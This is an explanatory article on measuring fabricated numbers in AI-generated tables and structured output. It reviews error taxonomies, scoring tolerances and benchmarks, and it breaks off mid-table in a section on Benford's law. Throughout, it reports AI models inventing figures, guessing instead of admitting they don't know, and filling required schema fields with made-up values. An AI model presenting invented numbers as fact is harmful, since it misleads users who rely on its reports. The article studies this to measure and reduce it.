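# Measuring Fabricated Numbers in AI-Generated Tables, Time Series and Charts

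## What counts as a fabricated number, and how is it counted?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write tables, time series and chart data as readily as prose. A model may copy a figure from a document, compute it from other figures, reproduce it from its training text or invent it, and the finished table looks the same in every case. Researchers often call the resulting errors "hallucination", but *Benford's Curse* (2025) points out that numerical hallucination has no agreed definition. The term covers miscounting, misquoted numbers and invented values. A fabricated number is, more narrowly, a figure presented as fact that no source, supplied data or valid calculation supports.

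### How a model writes a number

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and that token joins the context for the following step, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. Numbers go through the same process as words. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models write one digit per token, while newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. With one digit per token, the probability of the figure 8282 is a product:

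P(8282) = P(8) × P(2 after 8) × P(8 after 82) × P(2 after 828)

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses this rule for numerals of fixed length. A model that gave each correct digit of a four-digit figure a probability of 0.9 would write the whole figure correctly about 66% of the time. The model doesn't look up a value at any step, and it produces well-memorised digits and arbitrary ones by the same procedure.

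An error rate means little unless one knows what the model had to work from, because this makes a large difference to the result. In a closed-book answer, the model has only what it learned in training, with no documents, search or other tools. In a grounded answer, it works from data or documents that someone supplied or a search retrieved. The Parametric test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses closed-book questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 short factual questions to 13 models closed-book. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 55.3% right. With tools switched on, performance was nearly perfect.

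### Five ways a figure can be wrong

Suppose that Arden, an invented country, generated 43.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, and a model's table gives another figure. That can come about in five ways:

- The figure has no source at all. The model wrote 44.7, and no statistic, document or calculation gives that value.
- The model miscopied. The document had 43.0 and the table has 34.0.
- The model miscalculated. It had the correct quarterly figures and added them up wrongly.
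- The number is right but sits under the wrong label or period. The 2023 column holds 41.2, which is the figure for 2022.
- The number comes from an outdated version. The statistics office first published 42.6 and later revised it.

It seems more useful to reserve "fabricated" for figures that were not copied or calculated, even wrongly, from a source than to apply the definition literally, which would also include the miscopied 34.0 because no source supports it. A checker with the document can trace a miscopied or miscalculated figure back to the original and find the step that went wrong.

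A wrongly labelled number can be hard to notice because its digits are genuine. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that analysed Amadeus IT Group using the financial statements of Amadeus Fire AG, an unrelated company. It also lists "carryover" errors, where a model reuses a stale value from one of its own earlier responses. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on US company filings, has separate categories for the wrong fiscal period, the wrong unit or scale, and correct inputs used in the wrong formula. A unit error fits best with the wrong labels because only the unit is wrong.

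Some evidence suggests that AI models make different kinds of errors from people. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 375 wrong numerical answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and found that most replaced the right number with a different one of the same length. Across these and 245 wrong answers from a Japanese benchmark, it found only one case of the digit, unit and character-conversion slips that the paper treats as characteristic of human text. But HaluEval's creators deliberately induced its errors, so that sample is weak evidence of the errors models make on their own.

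### The 2024 study of financial summaries

In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first taxonomy of numeric hallucination. They had several models summarise the management-discussion sections of 1,000 annual reports that US companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The lead author then checked the numbers in summaries of 20 reports for each of three models: Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. For each number, this meant extracting every report sentence that contained the same value, looking for one that matched in context, and searching the whole report if none did. Numbers that still lacked support went into one of four categories.

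| Error type | Meaning | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | No counterpart in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | Wrong calculation from reported figures | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | Reported figure rounded wrongly | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | Reported figure attached to something else | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
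| Stated total | Share of all checked numbers | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |

Context mismatches were the most common error for all three models, and outright fabrications were comparatively rare. A typical context mismatch would be reporting $75 million of profit as $75 million of debt. In one arithmetic error, a summary gave the total of a company's unsecured loans of $300 million and $250 million as $600 million.

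These percentages come from small samples. They imply about 250 checked numbers for each Claude model and about 120 for GPT-4, of which two per Claude model and none for GPT-4 were fabricated. The error categories also sum to less than the stated totals for Claude 2.0 (4.85% against 6.48%) and GPT-4 (4.92% against 5.74%). Some judgements look debatable too. The paper's example of a context mismatch is a summary that gives marketplace subscriptions as 89% of 2018 revenue, but the report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so most readers would accept the summary as true. The ranking of error types is plausible, but it comes from one annotator and three models that have long since been replaced.

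A more reliable finding is that 86% of the numbers that appeared in Claude 2.0's summaries but not in the reports came from simple operations such as rounding or taking a difference. A checker who counted all of these numbers as fabricated would have been wrong about most of them, and would have missed every context mismatch.

Not all language models have low fabrication rates, and the rate can differ greatly between versions of the same model. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared a base model with versions further trained on financial material. It found overt fabrications, meaning invented amounts in currency format, in 5.4% of 240 test samples for the base model, 82.5% for one tuned version, and 90.8% for a version that also had numeracy training. These are shares of samples, whereas Cao and colleagues counted shares of numbers, so the levels are not comparable.

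### Origin and value

Whether a number is fabricated depends on where it came from, not on whether it is correct. If a model invents the number of women on a nine-member committee by picking evenly from zero to nine, the fabricated number has a one in ten chance of being right.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates output that contradicts its source ("intrinsic" hallucination) from output that the source neither supports nor contradicts ("extrinsic" hallucination), and notes that the extrinsic kind is sometimes true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. By that definition, a model that repeats a figure from its training data that has since gone out of date is factually wrong but not hallucinating.

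Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two criteria formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under a faithfulness rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if it makes a claim that the reference answers don't support. Under a factual-correctness rule, it counts only if it makes a claim that the reference answers contradict, or a specific claim, such as a date or a number, that is false. The rules give different labels when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference answers lack. A human annotator labelled 900 answers from three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) for factual correctness, and automated graders labelled the same answers. Graders with a faithfulness-style prompt tended to flag true statements as hallucinations. For most pairings of grader and model, a prompt about factual correctness brought the labels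 closer to the human ones.

In a grounded task, a checker has the source and can establish both where a number came from and whether it is correct. Bang and colleagues observe that in a closed-book task, the supporting text could be anywhere in the training data. Most closed-book studies therefore count wrong numbers and can only infer how many the model made up.

### Cell accuracy, whole-table accuracy, coverage and tolerance

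A cell is the value at one row and column of a table. Cell accuracy is the share of cells that match the reference values, which the scorer takes as correct. For official figures, finding the right reference series is a separate task. Whole-table accuracy is the share of tables in which every cell matches. Coverage is the share of requested cells that the model fills.

When a model leaves some answers blank, its accuracy depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those attempted. Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 94.6% of their questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. GPT-5 got 50.9% of all questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%, but their accuracy on attempted questions was nearly the same, at 53.8% and 54.1%. Many benchmarks combine the two measures in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of given answers that are right and the share of requested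 answers that are right.

Scores are much lower when a whole table must be right than when cells are scored individually. In *WideSearch* (2025), a benchmark of large tables compiled from the web, people working alone with any tools they liked scored 82.4 on cells but got only 20% of tables entirely right. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) ran a similar test on Korean sources with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 for finding the right rows, 74.3 for the cells in matched rows and 53.7 for complete rows, and got 19.3% of tables entirely right. (The cells include names and dates as well as numbers. "Item-F1" refers to cells in *WideSearch* and to rows in *Ko-WideSearch*, so those two columns are not comparable.) If each cell independently had a 74.3% chance of being right, even an eight-cell table would be entirely right only about 9% of the time. The higher observed figure suggests that errors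 are concentrated in some of the tables.

Tolerance is the largest difference from the reference that still counts as correct, and it varies widely between papers. *AraTable* (2025) allows ±0.005, so an answer of 4.50% is wrong if the reference is 4.51%. *SciTaRC* (2026) allows a difference of one in the last significant digit, which would make the same answer correct. *RelationalFactQA* (Satriani, Veltri and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of closed-book table generation, allows ±10%, so any answer from about 4.06% to 4.96% would pass. The paper's opening example of a table error gives Maricopa County an area of 8,500 square miles instead of 9,224, but that figure is 7.8% off and would count as correct under the benchmark's scoring.

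Haas and colleagues generally require an exact match for counts up to 50, and allow an error of about 1% for counts up to 10,000 and about 5% above that. Adding these tolerances to the answer key raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. One answer that changed from wrong to right gave 8,333 United Nations volunteers where the reference was 8,282. A near miss like this may come from rounding, an older source or a good guess, so a wider tolerance also accepts more invented numbers that happen to be close.

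### One table, scored several ways

Here is an invented example. Someone asks a model for electricity generation, in terawatt-hours (TWh), for three countries and two years.

| Country | 2022, reference | 2022, model | 2023, reference | 2023, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 41.2 | 41.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |
| Belmar | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 | (blank) |
| Corvia | 112.6 | 112.6 GWh | 118.4 | 118.4 |

Arden's 2023 figure is 1.2% too high. Corvia's 2022 figure has the right digits but the wrong unit. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a thousandth of a terawatt-hour. Coverage is five of six cells, or 83%, under any scoring rule.

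| Scoring rule | Cell accuracy (of 6) | Accuracy on filled cells (of 5) | Fully correct rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, units converted | 50% | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| Within 1%, units converted | 50% | 60% | 0 of 3 |
| Within 5%, units converted | 67% | 80% | 1 of 3 |
| Within 5%, units ignored | 83% | 100% | 2 of 3 |

Whole-table accuracy is zero under all four rules because of the blank cell. A scorer who used the last rule and ignored blanks would pass the whole table.

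Jeong strips thousands separators and trailing units before comparing numbers, because otherwise a correct "12,742 km" would fail against a reference of "12742". Applied to Corvia, the same step would hide an error of a factor of 1,000. *TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) checks units, counts missing, extra and partly matching cells separately, and weights a partial match by the proportional size of the discrepancy. Arden's error is then 1.2% of the true value and Corvia's is 99.9%, whereas a plain count of wrong cells treats them as equal.

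If the model had guessed 8.9 for Belmar instead of leaving it blank, coverage would have risen to 100% and exact-match cell accuracy would have stayed at 50%, while accuracy on filled cells would have dropped from 60% to 50%. Scoring over all requested cells can therefore encourage guessing, because a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank.

These scores also don't depend on where Arden's 43.5 came from. The cell is out of date if the statistics office published 43.5 and later revised it, and fabricated if nobody ever published it and no calculation yields it, but it receives the same mark either way.

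## Do models get more numbers wrong in a table than in prose?

A table usually contains more wrong numbers than a paragraph because it contains more numbers. It is harder to establish whether each number is also more likely to be wrong. Models do badly when they write large tables from memory, but they also lose accuracy in long prose answers. No known study has a model give the same figures once in a table and once in prose. The better models make far fewer mistakes when they are given the data.

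### More figures, more errors

Suppose that each figure in an answer has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that an answer with *n* figures contains at least one error is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2% per figure, a paragraph with three figures contains at least one error about 6% of the time. A table covering seven countries over eight years has 56 figures and contains at least one error about 68% of the time. The average number of wrong figures is 0.06 in the paragraph and 1.12 in the table.

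| Error rate per figure | At least one error in 3 figures | At least one error in 56 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 24% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 68% |
| 5% | 14% | 94% |

The table's error rate per figure would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11% for the table to be as likely as the three-figure paragraph to contain no errors.

In practice, errors tend to occur in groups. A model that uses the wrong unit for a country may get that country's whole row wrong. If errors always affected all eight figures for a country at once, the same 2% rate would put an error in only 13% of the tables. The average number of wrong figures per table would still be 1.12, so each faulty table would contain many more of them.

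The same arithmetic would apply to a paragraph with 56 figures. But people rarely ask for that many in a paragraph, so tables carry more risk in ordinary use even if the format itself makes no difference.

### RelationalFactQA

The RelationalFactQA benchmark by Satriani and colleagues has 696 questions, each with a reference table. The tables average 27 rows, 5 columns and about 136 cells, but a few very large tables raise the average, and three quarters have eight rows or fewer. Topics include Nobel laureates, chemical elements and airports. The benchmark leaves out facts that change quickly, such as current GDP, so its scores may not apply to economic statistics.

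Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 gave closed-book answers in JSON, a structured text format that a program can turn into a table. The researchers kept asking for more rows until a model returned none. They tried plain questions, queries in the database language SQL, and a two-step method in which the model lists the underlying data and a program filters it. The table below gives the results for four of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

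| Model | Cells (F1), plain question | Whole rows, plain question | Cells (F1), two-step | Whole rows, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.3 | 22.5 | 65.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.9 | 14.9 | 67.7 | 15.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.0 | 7.6 | 47.7 | 9.0 |

The paper's main claim is that no model exceeds 25% factual accuracy, measured by whole rows. GPT-4.1 reproduced 24.7% of the reference rows with every cell right. Its scores for individual cells were more than twice as high, but those scores don't depend on which row a value is in, so a county's area still counts as correct when it is listed under another county.

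The questions test more than memory, too. Only ten of them ask for data without a condition. On those ten, GPT-4.1's average of the cell and row scores was 84.5 with a plain question and 99.5 with the two-step method. On questions with a numerical condition, it was 39.0 and 38.2. Ten questions are a small sample and may cover easier topics, but the contrast suggests the low headline figure partly reflects what the questions ask for.

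The smaller models generally did worse on numbers than on text. With a plain question, Llama 3.3 70B scored 22.5 on questions with purely numerical answers and 39.1 on those with purely textual answers. GPT-4.1 scored 51.1 and 51.5, and with the two-step method it did better on numbers than on text. The benchmark's ±10% tolerance may have raised the numerical scores.

Whole-row accuracy fell as questions asked for more columns. Some of that drop is inevitable, because a wider row has more cells that must all be right. Cell scores were steadier, and for some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, they tended to rise with the number of columns. So the main benchmark gives little evidence that an individual value becomes less accurate in a wider table.

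Satriani and colleagues tested that possibility separately. They asked for data on the 23 Italian footballers at the 2016 European Championship, starting with surnames alone and adding columns until there were 57. Each time, they scored only the surnames. According to the paper's introduction, accuracy on a single attribute falls from 1.0 to 0.2 as the number of requested attributes rises from 1 to 50. The appendix reports a smaller drop for GPT-4.1, from 1.0 to 0.516 with 53 columns. The introduction also describes the decline as independent of the column's position, but in a further experiment in the appendix, with 30 columns, the surnames were most accurate in the first column and less accurate towards the middle.

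GPT-4.1 may not have got any surnames wrong, because F1 scores also fall when a model leaves players out. A model that listed only eight of the 23 players, all correctly, would have perfect precision and a recall of 8/23. Its F1 score would be 16/31, or 0.516, the same as GPT-4.1's.

In an experiment on US counties, the model gave nearly perfect results when asked for counties and their states. When the request also included area, it returned only 51 of 3,246 counties. Three of those were county and state combinations that don't exist, and 40 had the wrong area.

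The Maricopa County error comes from the same data. The model wrote 8,500 square miles in a table, but gave the correct 9,224 when asked about that county alone. Evidently a model can write a wrong figure in a table even when it can produce the right one. Satriani and colleagues write that this happens often, but they don't give a rate.

### WikiTabGen

An earlier benchmark, WikiTabGen, uses much larger tables. In *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2024) gave four models the column names and a short description of a Wikipedia table, and asked them to write the rest from memory. One table lists the long jumper Susen Tiedtke's results by year, competition, venue and position. The 100 test tables average 453 cells, and 62% of their columns contain numbers or dates.

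The scoring is also much stricter than in RelationalFactQA. A number must be within 0.1% of the reference, and a cell counts only if the model also identified its row correctly. For Tiedtke's results, the model must get both the year and the competition right. GPT-4 had the best F1 score, at 19.6. In the published version of the paper, Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, and Llama 3.1 405B came first with 23.4, or 25.4 under a looser rule for matching cells.

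Scores fell as tables got larger and as the share of columns with numbers or dates rose. In the 2024 version, the share of such columns affected scores only for data cells, not for the cells that identify a row. In that version, scores also recovered slightly for tables made up entirely of numbers and dates. The researchers attribute this to population tables with one row per year, where the row labels are easy to produce. These comparisons are between different tables, so subject matter could explain part of the pattern. A table of census figures may be harder than a list of films for reasons other than its digits.

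WikiTabGen also comes close to comparing tables with single questions. The researchers had each model write the whole table at once, then list the row labels and fill in every other cell in response to its own prompt. The results below exclude the row labels. Precision is the share of the cells a model wrote that are correct.

| Model | F1, whole table at once | F1, cell by cell | Precision, whole table at once | Precision, cell by cell |
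|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 16.3 | 23.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.3 | 13.8 | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0 | 13.0 | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.8 | 12.3 | 29.0% | 15.5% |

Precision fell for all four models with separate prompts. It should have risen if writing a table caused the wrong figures. GPT-4o's F1 score improved, but only because the model found more of the rows.

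The comparison is imperfect because the cell-by-cell method produced longer lists of rows, which probably included more obscure ones. It also produced a larger share of wrong row labels, and a wrong label makes every cell in that row wrong. Llama 3.1 405B did better when it generated the whole table at once for tables of 100 to 250 cells, but it did better one row at a time for larger tables. Even so, the results give no reason to think that the Maricopa example is typical.

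A further test suggests that missing knowledge is the bigger problem. The researchers supplied the correct row labels and asked for one row at a time, so the models never had to write a long table. GPT-4o's F1 score on the remaining cells was 26.1 and Llama 3.1 405B's was 30.9. Both were roughly double the models' scores with their own row labels, but most of the cells were still missing or wrong.

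### Long answers in prose

RelationalFactQA and WikiTabGen compare tables with answers to single questions. Neither compares tables with prose that states the same facts, and an answer with many facts may be less accurate in any format.

ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that this happens in prose. They wrote 3,000 factual questions based on 600 Wikipedia articles, five per article. Sixteen small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question separately and also answered a single longer query that covered all five. Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions. In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

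Some of that decline could come from the order of the questions, if the later ones were harder. The comparison between separate and combined questions avoids this problem because it uses the same facts in both. Most models were right both times or wrong both times on 73% to 78% of the facts. On the rest, they were right in one setting and wrong in the other, as with Maricopa County, but with no table involved. Many of these facts are definitions or concepts, so the rates don't apply directly to numbers.

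Longer free-form answers have a similar problem, even when the prompt doesn't specify which facts to include. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers, among other explanations, that a model runs out of facts it knows reliably and has to add details it is less sure of. A request for a 56-cell table would have the same effect, because the model can't fill in only the cells it knows.

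Much of the gap between tables and single questions therefore probably comes from the number of facts requested. The existing studies can't show whether rows and columns widen it.

### Changing only the output format

Isolating the effect of a table would require asking for the same figures in a table and in prose, then scoring both the same way. No known study has done this. The nearest evidence comes from research on other kinds of structured output.

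In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models the same competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and changed only the format of the answer. They compared free text with JSON and XML (both structured data formats), Markdown (a simple markup for headings, lists and tables) and LaTeX (a typesetting language). The "format tax" is the accuracy of the free-text answers minus the accuracy of the formatted ones.

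All six models with downloadable weights were less accurate on average when they had to use a format. When the software didn't force the output to be valid, the average drop ranged from 0.9 percentage points for Olmo 3.1 32B to 6.6 for Qwen3 8B. Most of the drop came from the instruction to use a format, and forcing valid output added relatively little. The models recovered much of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer.

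Newer commercial models mostly didn't have this problem. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better with a format than without one. GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the software forced it to produce valid output in a format other than JSON.

These results make it less plausible that structured output always lowers accuracy. They don't show whether it does so in tables of figures, because recalling 56 numbers is a different task from solving a puzzle and putting the answer into JSON.

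### When the model has the data

FAITH and RAGTruth, two benchmarks of grounded answers that often come up in discussions of errors with tables, both put the structured data in the input and have the model write text.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) took sentences from the annual reports of 453 large US companies and hid one number in each of 2,406 test items. The model received the report's tables and the surrounding sentences, and had to supply the missing number. The scoring allowed for rounding and for different ways of writing the same amount.

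| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% |

The researchers kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the context was enough to work it out, which may favour those three models. But the three did about as well on a separate set of 300 numbers chosen by human experts, scoring between 89.7% and 95.0%. At least one of the figures published for Claude Sonnet 4 must be wrong, because its results by type of calculation imply an overall accuracy of no more than about 93%.

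GPT-4.1 got 91.1% of simple lookups right, but 77.8% of calculations that combined two different measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline. Many of Llama 3.3 70B's errors were in scale, such as writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting these alone would have raised its accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

One item shows how a grounded error, a miscalculation rather than a fabricated number, can look reasonable. An investment fund had bought 90% of a venture that owned a shopping centre, and the model had to give the price of that stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the centre's $62.1 million purchase price to get $55.9 million, without first subtracting the mortgage debt. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a table to work out a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted it from the purchase price and took 90% of the remainder to get the correct answer, $20.2 million.

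*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) appears to show that structured data causes far more errors than prose. The dataset contains almost 18,000 responses from six models available in 2023, and human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support. In the data-to-text task, the models described a restaurant or nightlife venue using JSON data and up to three customer reviews. Hallucinations appeared in 68.6% of those descriptions, compared with 29.1% of answers to questions about web passages and about 30% of news summaries.

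The descriptions were somewhat longer, but length doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 had 0.27 hallucinated passages per hundred words in the descriptions, 0.06 in the answers and 0.08 in the summaries.

This is weak evidence about numbers, though. The data fields mostly covered amenities such as parking, Wi-Fi and outdoor seating. When a field was blank and the model wrote that the restaurant didn't offer the service, the annotators counted it as a hallucination. That rule is fair, but it tests how models treat missing information more than how well they copy figures. The three tasks also differed in source material as well as data format.

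Two other studies suggest that structured input needn't cause many numerical errors:

- Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *StructText*, had models write short passages from individual table rows, with 71,539 examples from 49 datasets. The models reproduced numbers and dates with high fidelity.
- *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models identical content as a table, prose, Markdown or plain text, and tested whether they could retrieve facts from it. In the five comparisons where the formats clearly differed, none was consistently best. Prose came first or tied for first in three of them.

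The second study is the closest match to the missing experiment because it presents the same facts in both tables and prose. But it varies the format of what the model reads, so it doesn't test what happens when the model has to write the table.

### Results for newer models

RelationalFactQA, WikiTabGen and FAITH have no known reruns on models released in 2026. The FAITH project page still lists only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores above are therefore a poor guide to how often current models make these errors.

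*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a related task, filling in JSON fields from supplied text, including transcripts of documents and meetings. GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON with the right fields 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and it got every value right in 46.9% of cases. The best model for ordinary text sources got 83.0% of values right.

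These figures probably overstate the number of real mistakes, because the scoring requires an exact match and marks "United States" wrong if the reference answer is "American". Many of the values also aren't numbers. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they work for a company whose own model is in the ranking, although it didn't come first. The benchmark shows that a model can fill in a structure almost perfectly and still put wrong values in it, but without a prose version of the task, it can't show whether the JSON format itself caused any of the errors.

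*REAP* (2026) tested three small models on closed-book recall of facts, with answers written in JSON. With a simple prompt, the hardest facts included long lists, such as all the winners of an award, and precise quantities, such as areas and capacities. Prompts that made the models reason before answering improved results for all three. Mistral 24B then reached an F1 score of 65 on the validation questions and Gemma 2 9B reached 51. The two had performed about equally with the simple prompt, partly because both struggled to produce valid JSON. Some of what looks like poor recall in a table may therefore be trouble with the format, at least in small models.

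## Why does a model fill a cell with a plausible wrong number?

A wrong figure from a language model usually looks plausible because the model writes likely continuations of the text so far. A likely unemployment rate for a county resembles the rates of other counties, so a model that hasn't reliably learned the true rate tends to write something like 4.1% rather than 41%. This doesn't explain why the model writes a figure at all, or why the figure is sometimes less accurate than the model's own information would allow.

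Three explanations have some experimental support. First, models are expected to fill every cell in a table or form, which makes them less likely to answer "unknown". Second, models tend to choose some digits over others, possibly because of patterns in their training text. Third, a model's internal state can contain information that isn't reflected in the number it writes. Only the first explanation is specific to tables and forms, since the other two can apply to any number a model writes.

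### The format asks for a value

A model partway through a column of numbers will most likely continue with another number, even though in prose it could write that a country published no figure for 2023. Developers often give a model a schema, which can make this tendency much stronger. The schema lists the fields of the answer, the type of value each one takes and which ones the model must fill. If a field requires a number, "unknown" makes the whole answer invalid. Some systems also let the model choose only tokens that the schema permits.

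*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the effect by giving 13 models the same input and question and changing only the format of the answer. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text. The model had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the input. It answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field, or in JSON that required a value in every field. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction, with 40 trials per format in most cases.

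| Model | Prose | JSON, blanks allowed | JSON, values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Average of nine open-weight models | 91% | 94% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction in prose but always did when the schema left no alternative. Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination, but the results from the other models support this less well. The open-weight models, which had at most 26 billion parameters, invented reactions in most prose answers too, so required fields could add only about nine points to their average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, which is honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat it as a failure.

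Allowing blanks solved the problem for GPT-5.5 but did little for most of the open models. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that enforced the schema but still allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. In 40 trials each, none of the five gave that answer for the overall sentiment or left the themes or the sample reaction blank. Two of them gave it for how controversial the post was, 12 times in all, so the models could produce the phrase but rarely did.

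Instructions didn't reliably help either. In a smaller test, with ten trials per model, Usman told six models not to infer sentiment. When the fields were required, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. It stopped Phi-4 from inventing anything, and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly avoided inventing values with or without the instruction.

The type of field also mattered. In a second set of tests, the models had to summarise customer-support calls without transcripts. GPT-5.5 picked a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation. It wrote "no quote available" instead, because a text field has room for a disclaimer. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

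None of these fields held a number, and no known experiment has compared required and optional cells in a table of statistics. The results for different field types still suggest that the risk would be greatest in a JSON field that accepts only numbers. Like the fixed list, such a field has no room for a disclaimer unless the developer allows a blank. A table in a chat window is ordinary text, so any cell can hold "n/a".

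Sometimes the developer's instructions cause the model to enter a misleading value. *SO-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark in which models extract structured data from images, and its prompt gives rules for filling required fields that the model can't read from the image. A text field gets a row of hash signs, which a reader would notice. A field with a fixed list of options gets the first option unless the schema supplies a default, and nothing distinguishes that entry from a real observation. A zero in a numerical field would be just as misleading.

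*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) provides a little evidence from actual statistics. It compared several ways of asking a language model for financial figures on US companies. When given an unfinished sentence that stopped where the number should go, which is a bit like an empty cell, the model supplied a figure essentially every time. When asked a direct question, it did so for 79% to 97% of companies, depending on the statistic, even though it had been instructed to give its best estimate if it didn't know. But for statistics on US counties, the model nearly always gave a number in response to either prompt.

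### How often current models guess

Models also guess when nothing in the format forces them to, and they differ enormously in how often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as business, law and health. It takes points off for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

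The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate excludes them too.

The rates for autumn 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and from the test's results page.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
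|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model can also have a high rate when few of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test, gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it didn't get right.

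Suppose a model can correctly recall 40 of the 56 figures in the seven-country example from the previous section. It would write fewer than one wrong figure, on average, among the other 16 at a rate of 4%, and about nine at 59%. This assumes that the rates carry over from questions to table cells, which nobody has tested. GPT-5.5's results in Usman's experiment give reason to doubt that they do, because a model that avoids fabricating numbers in prose may still fabricate them when it has to fill in a form.

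Guess rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, which included easier questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones above. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than they were wrong.

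### Digit habits

The guess rate shows how often a model writes a wrong answer, but not which one. Models may write certain wrong numbers partly because some digits are more common than others in their training text.

Benford's law describes the first digits of many real-world quantities. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
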